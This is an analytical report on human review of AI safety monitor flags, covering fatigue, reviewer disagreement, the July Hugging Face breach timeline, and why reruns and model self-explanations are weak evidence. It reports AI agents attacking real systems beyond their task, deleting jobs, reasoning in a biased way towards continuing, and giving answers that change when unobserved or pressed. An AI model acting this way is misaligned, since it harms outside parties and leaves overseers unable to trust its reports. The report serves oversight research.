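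Turan simulated what could happen when a reviewer gets too many referrals. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further referral, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it referred every action. These figures depend on the assumed fatigue, so they are not evidence about people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene as one way systems of agents can fail.

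Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that check training environments, the automatically scored tasks a model practises on. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

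Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The finding is direct evidence that expert reviewers sometimes dismiss true flags, though the company does not say how many, and judging a training task differs from judging an agent's behaviour.

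Investigations after an incident can flag more records than people can review. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found those four incidents again, but no others as serious. At one minute each, reading the 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work, so people could judge only what Claude passed on.

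### Severity and deadlines

After its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI connected its monitors to an alert system. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity, according to its technical report on the incident. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

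Under this rule, responders pause when in doubt. The decision rule from the chemical plant supports pausing when a pause is cheap. Suppose that pausing an evaluation costs £2,000 and letting a real breach continue costs £2 million. Responders should then pause even if they think the flag is probably false, unless they are more than 99.9% sure.

The rule still relies on people to judge which alarms are false, and Anthropic's experience with training environments shows that they can get this wrong. Frequent false pages could also produce a cry-wolf effect.

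In some Anthropic evaluations, if a classifier detects an agent trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts someone. That person determines what happened and whether to restart the task. They don't have to react quickly enough to prevent the action, though a false alarm still interrupts the test.

### What makes a flag hard to judge

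Reviewers may not agree on what is risky. Turan had three AI models act as reviewers and sort the 125 actions into those that were safe, those that needed approval and those to block. One model played a cautious person, one a pragmatic person and one a strict rule-follower, so they are only a rough substitute for human reviewers.

Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

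kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Turan's reviewers had a kappa of 0.52, usually called moderate agreement. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the reviewers had used the three labels equally often, any two of them would have agreed by chance on a third of the actions, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on about 68%.

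The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer labeled only 45. The cautious and rule-following reviewers agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.71). The disagreement therefore seems to have been mostly about how much risk to accept. A company could reduce such disagreement by deciding in advance which actions always need escalation, instead of letting each reviewer set a personal threshold.

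Written rules help less with judging an AI system's intent. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive Anthropic system. No monitor covered the agent, and people found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

A full record doesn't always settle the question either. In one of the four Claude incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet simulated, and Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.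 Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements.

To test the explanation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

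A reviewer with 30 minutes cannot repeat that investigation, but she can usually tell whether an action was outside the agent's task and could cause harm. If both are true, that is enough to justify a pause. The voting guide described earlier similarly asks voters to report a wrong ballot whatever they think caused it.

### What people saw in the July incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report show how the company's staff responded to successive signs that something was wrong.

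| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The importance of this was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 5 July | Responders repairing an outage found unusual activity in an internal software store | They opened a security incident, had a rebuilt store online about five and a half hours later, and resumed evaluations |
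| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

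After the alert on 19 July, staff took about a day to connect the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Someone had seen related behaviour more than seven weeks before the alert. On 5 July, people also acted quickly, but they treated the agents' activity as a fault in the software store and repaired the store without recognising what the behaviour meant. The break-in followed within a week.

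OpenAI's monitors that read agents' reasoning covered most of its internal use of coding agents, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor for the investigation. A page would also have helped only if its recipients had understood its importance. A team had already seen some of the behaviour in May, but this did not lead to an effective response.

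Hugging Face had to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to The Record, its security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse them, but complained that the models' safety filters hindered this work.

### Rerunning the agent

The voting experiments suggest some mistakes that reviewers of AI systems could make, but this is an inference, because the experiments tested voters and not people who review flags.

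A reviewer who doubts a flag might run the agent again on the same task, but one clean result is weak evidence that the flag was wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. If the chance were the same in every run, a single rerun would look clean 92% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 35 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again.

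A model can also behave better in the original run than it usually does. In another of the Claude incidents, a research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the session, the model continued the attack in most cases.

Unlike a voter's second attempt, well-designed reruns of an AI agent can test an excuse such as "it didn't know". A voter who votes again gets one more observation, but a reviewer can rerun an agent hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model recognised that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what it did. Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package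 by its original route.

An attacker who alters only the first vote does so to avoid detection. An agent's bad behaviour can fail to reappear because its output varies from run to run, in which case more reruns help. But if a model behaves better because it recognises a rerun as a test, even a thousand clean reruns would be weak evidence. Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulated results apply to real systems.

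Rerunning an agent does not undo any damage from the first run, whereas a second vote replaces the first. If the rerun can reach the same systems, it may repeat the harm. The reviewer should therefore contain the agent and save the record before trying to reproduce what happened.

### Asking the model to explain itself

When operators ask a flagged model what it was doing, any reassurance comes from the system under suspicion. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. In one comparison, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note the operators would not read.

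The model's answers also changed when the researchers questioned it further. When it admitted some possibility of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Its answers depended on how a question was worded too, so two reviewers could question the same model and get different explanations.

A false explanation can also mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents in the test but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Auto mode avoids this risk by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model.

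However, a model under suspicion may not be trying to deceive anyone, unlike the person who put a false number on a voting website. The research model that stopped its attack acknowledged its biased reasoning when Anthropic questioned it. Investigators can also ask many copies of a model the same question at different points in a session and look for contradictions. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

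A reviewer who closes a flag because the model gave a good explanation makes the same mistake as the voters who believed the fake complaint website. A sensible rule would be that she can use the model's answer to find new things to check, but needs evidence from elsewhere to dismiss the flag.

### Designs to test

Very few studies measure how people respond to monitors' flags. The companies' accounts describe procedures and incidents but do not report how often reviewers recognise a true flag. The closest experiments, on approval prompts and code review, mostly tested people on work that no monitor had flagged. Turan suggests a human study of how reviewers tire, which would replace the simulation's assumptions with data.

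Researchers could test an independent log, a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. They could give reviewers a mix of harmful and harmless flagged sessions, showing one group only the log and another group both the log and the agent's explanation. If explanations mislead people as the fake complaint website did, the second group should dismiss more of the harmful sessions. The researchers would also have to count the harmless sessions each group escalated, because explanations may help people recognise false alarms.

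A named recipient might have helped with the observations in May, which did not lead to an effective response. A company could test this in a drill by giving some teams a general reporting address and others the name of the person on duty, then planting an anomaly for them to find. It would measure the share of teams whose report reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent, and how long that takes. The named person would also need a deputy, in case they are asleep or have left the company.

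Staff who report a problem could also receive confirmation from the person who has taken responsibility for it, and try another route if none arrives by a set deadline. In the complaint-code experiment, a missing confirmation led many deceived voters to complain again. A company will lose reports more often through neglect than through an attack, so an ordinary reply may be enough. But if AI agents can write to the reporting system, they could forge the reply, so the confirmation should come through a channel they cannot use. As with the complaint code, a confirmation proves only that the report arrived.

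Companies could measure how well the whole process works by planting simulated attacks at its start and counting how many lead a person to act. One a week would give 52 results a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of about 50% to within roughly 14 percentage points. The simulated attacks would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the fakes. The tests could also make reviewers more alert than usual, since someone who expects a test every week has more reason to read carefully than someone who has never seen a true flag.
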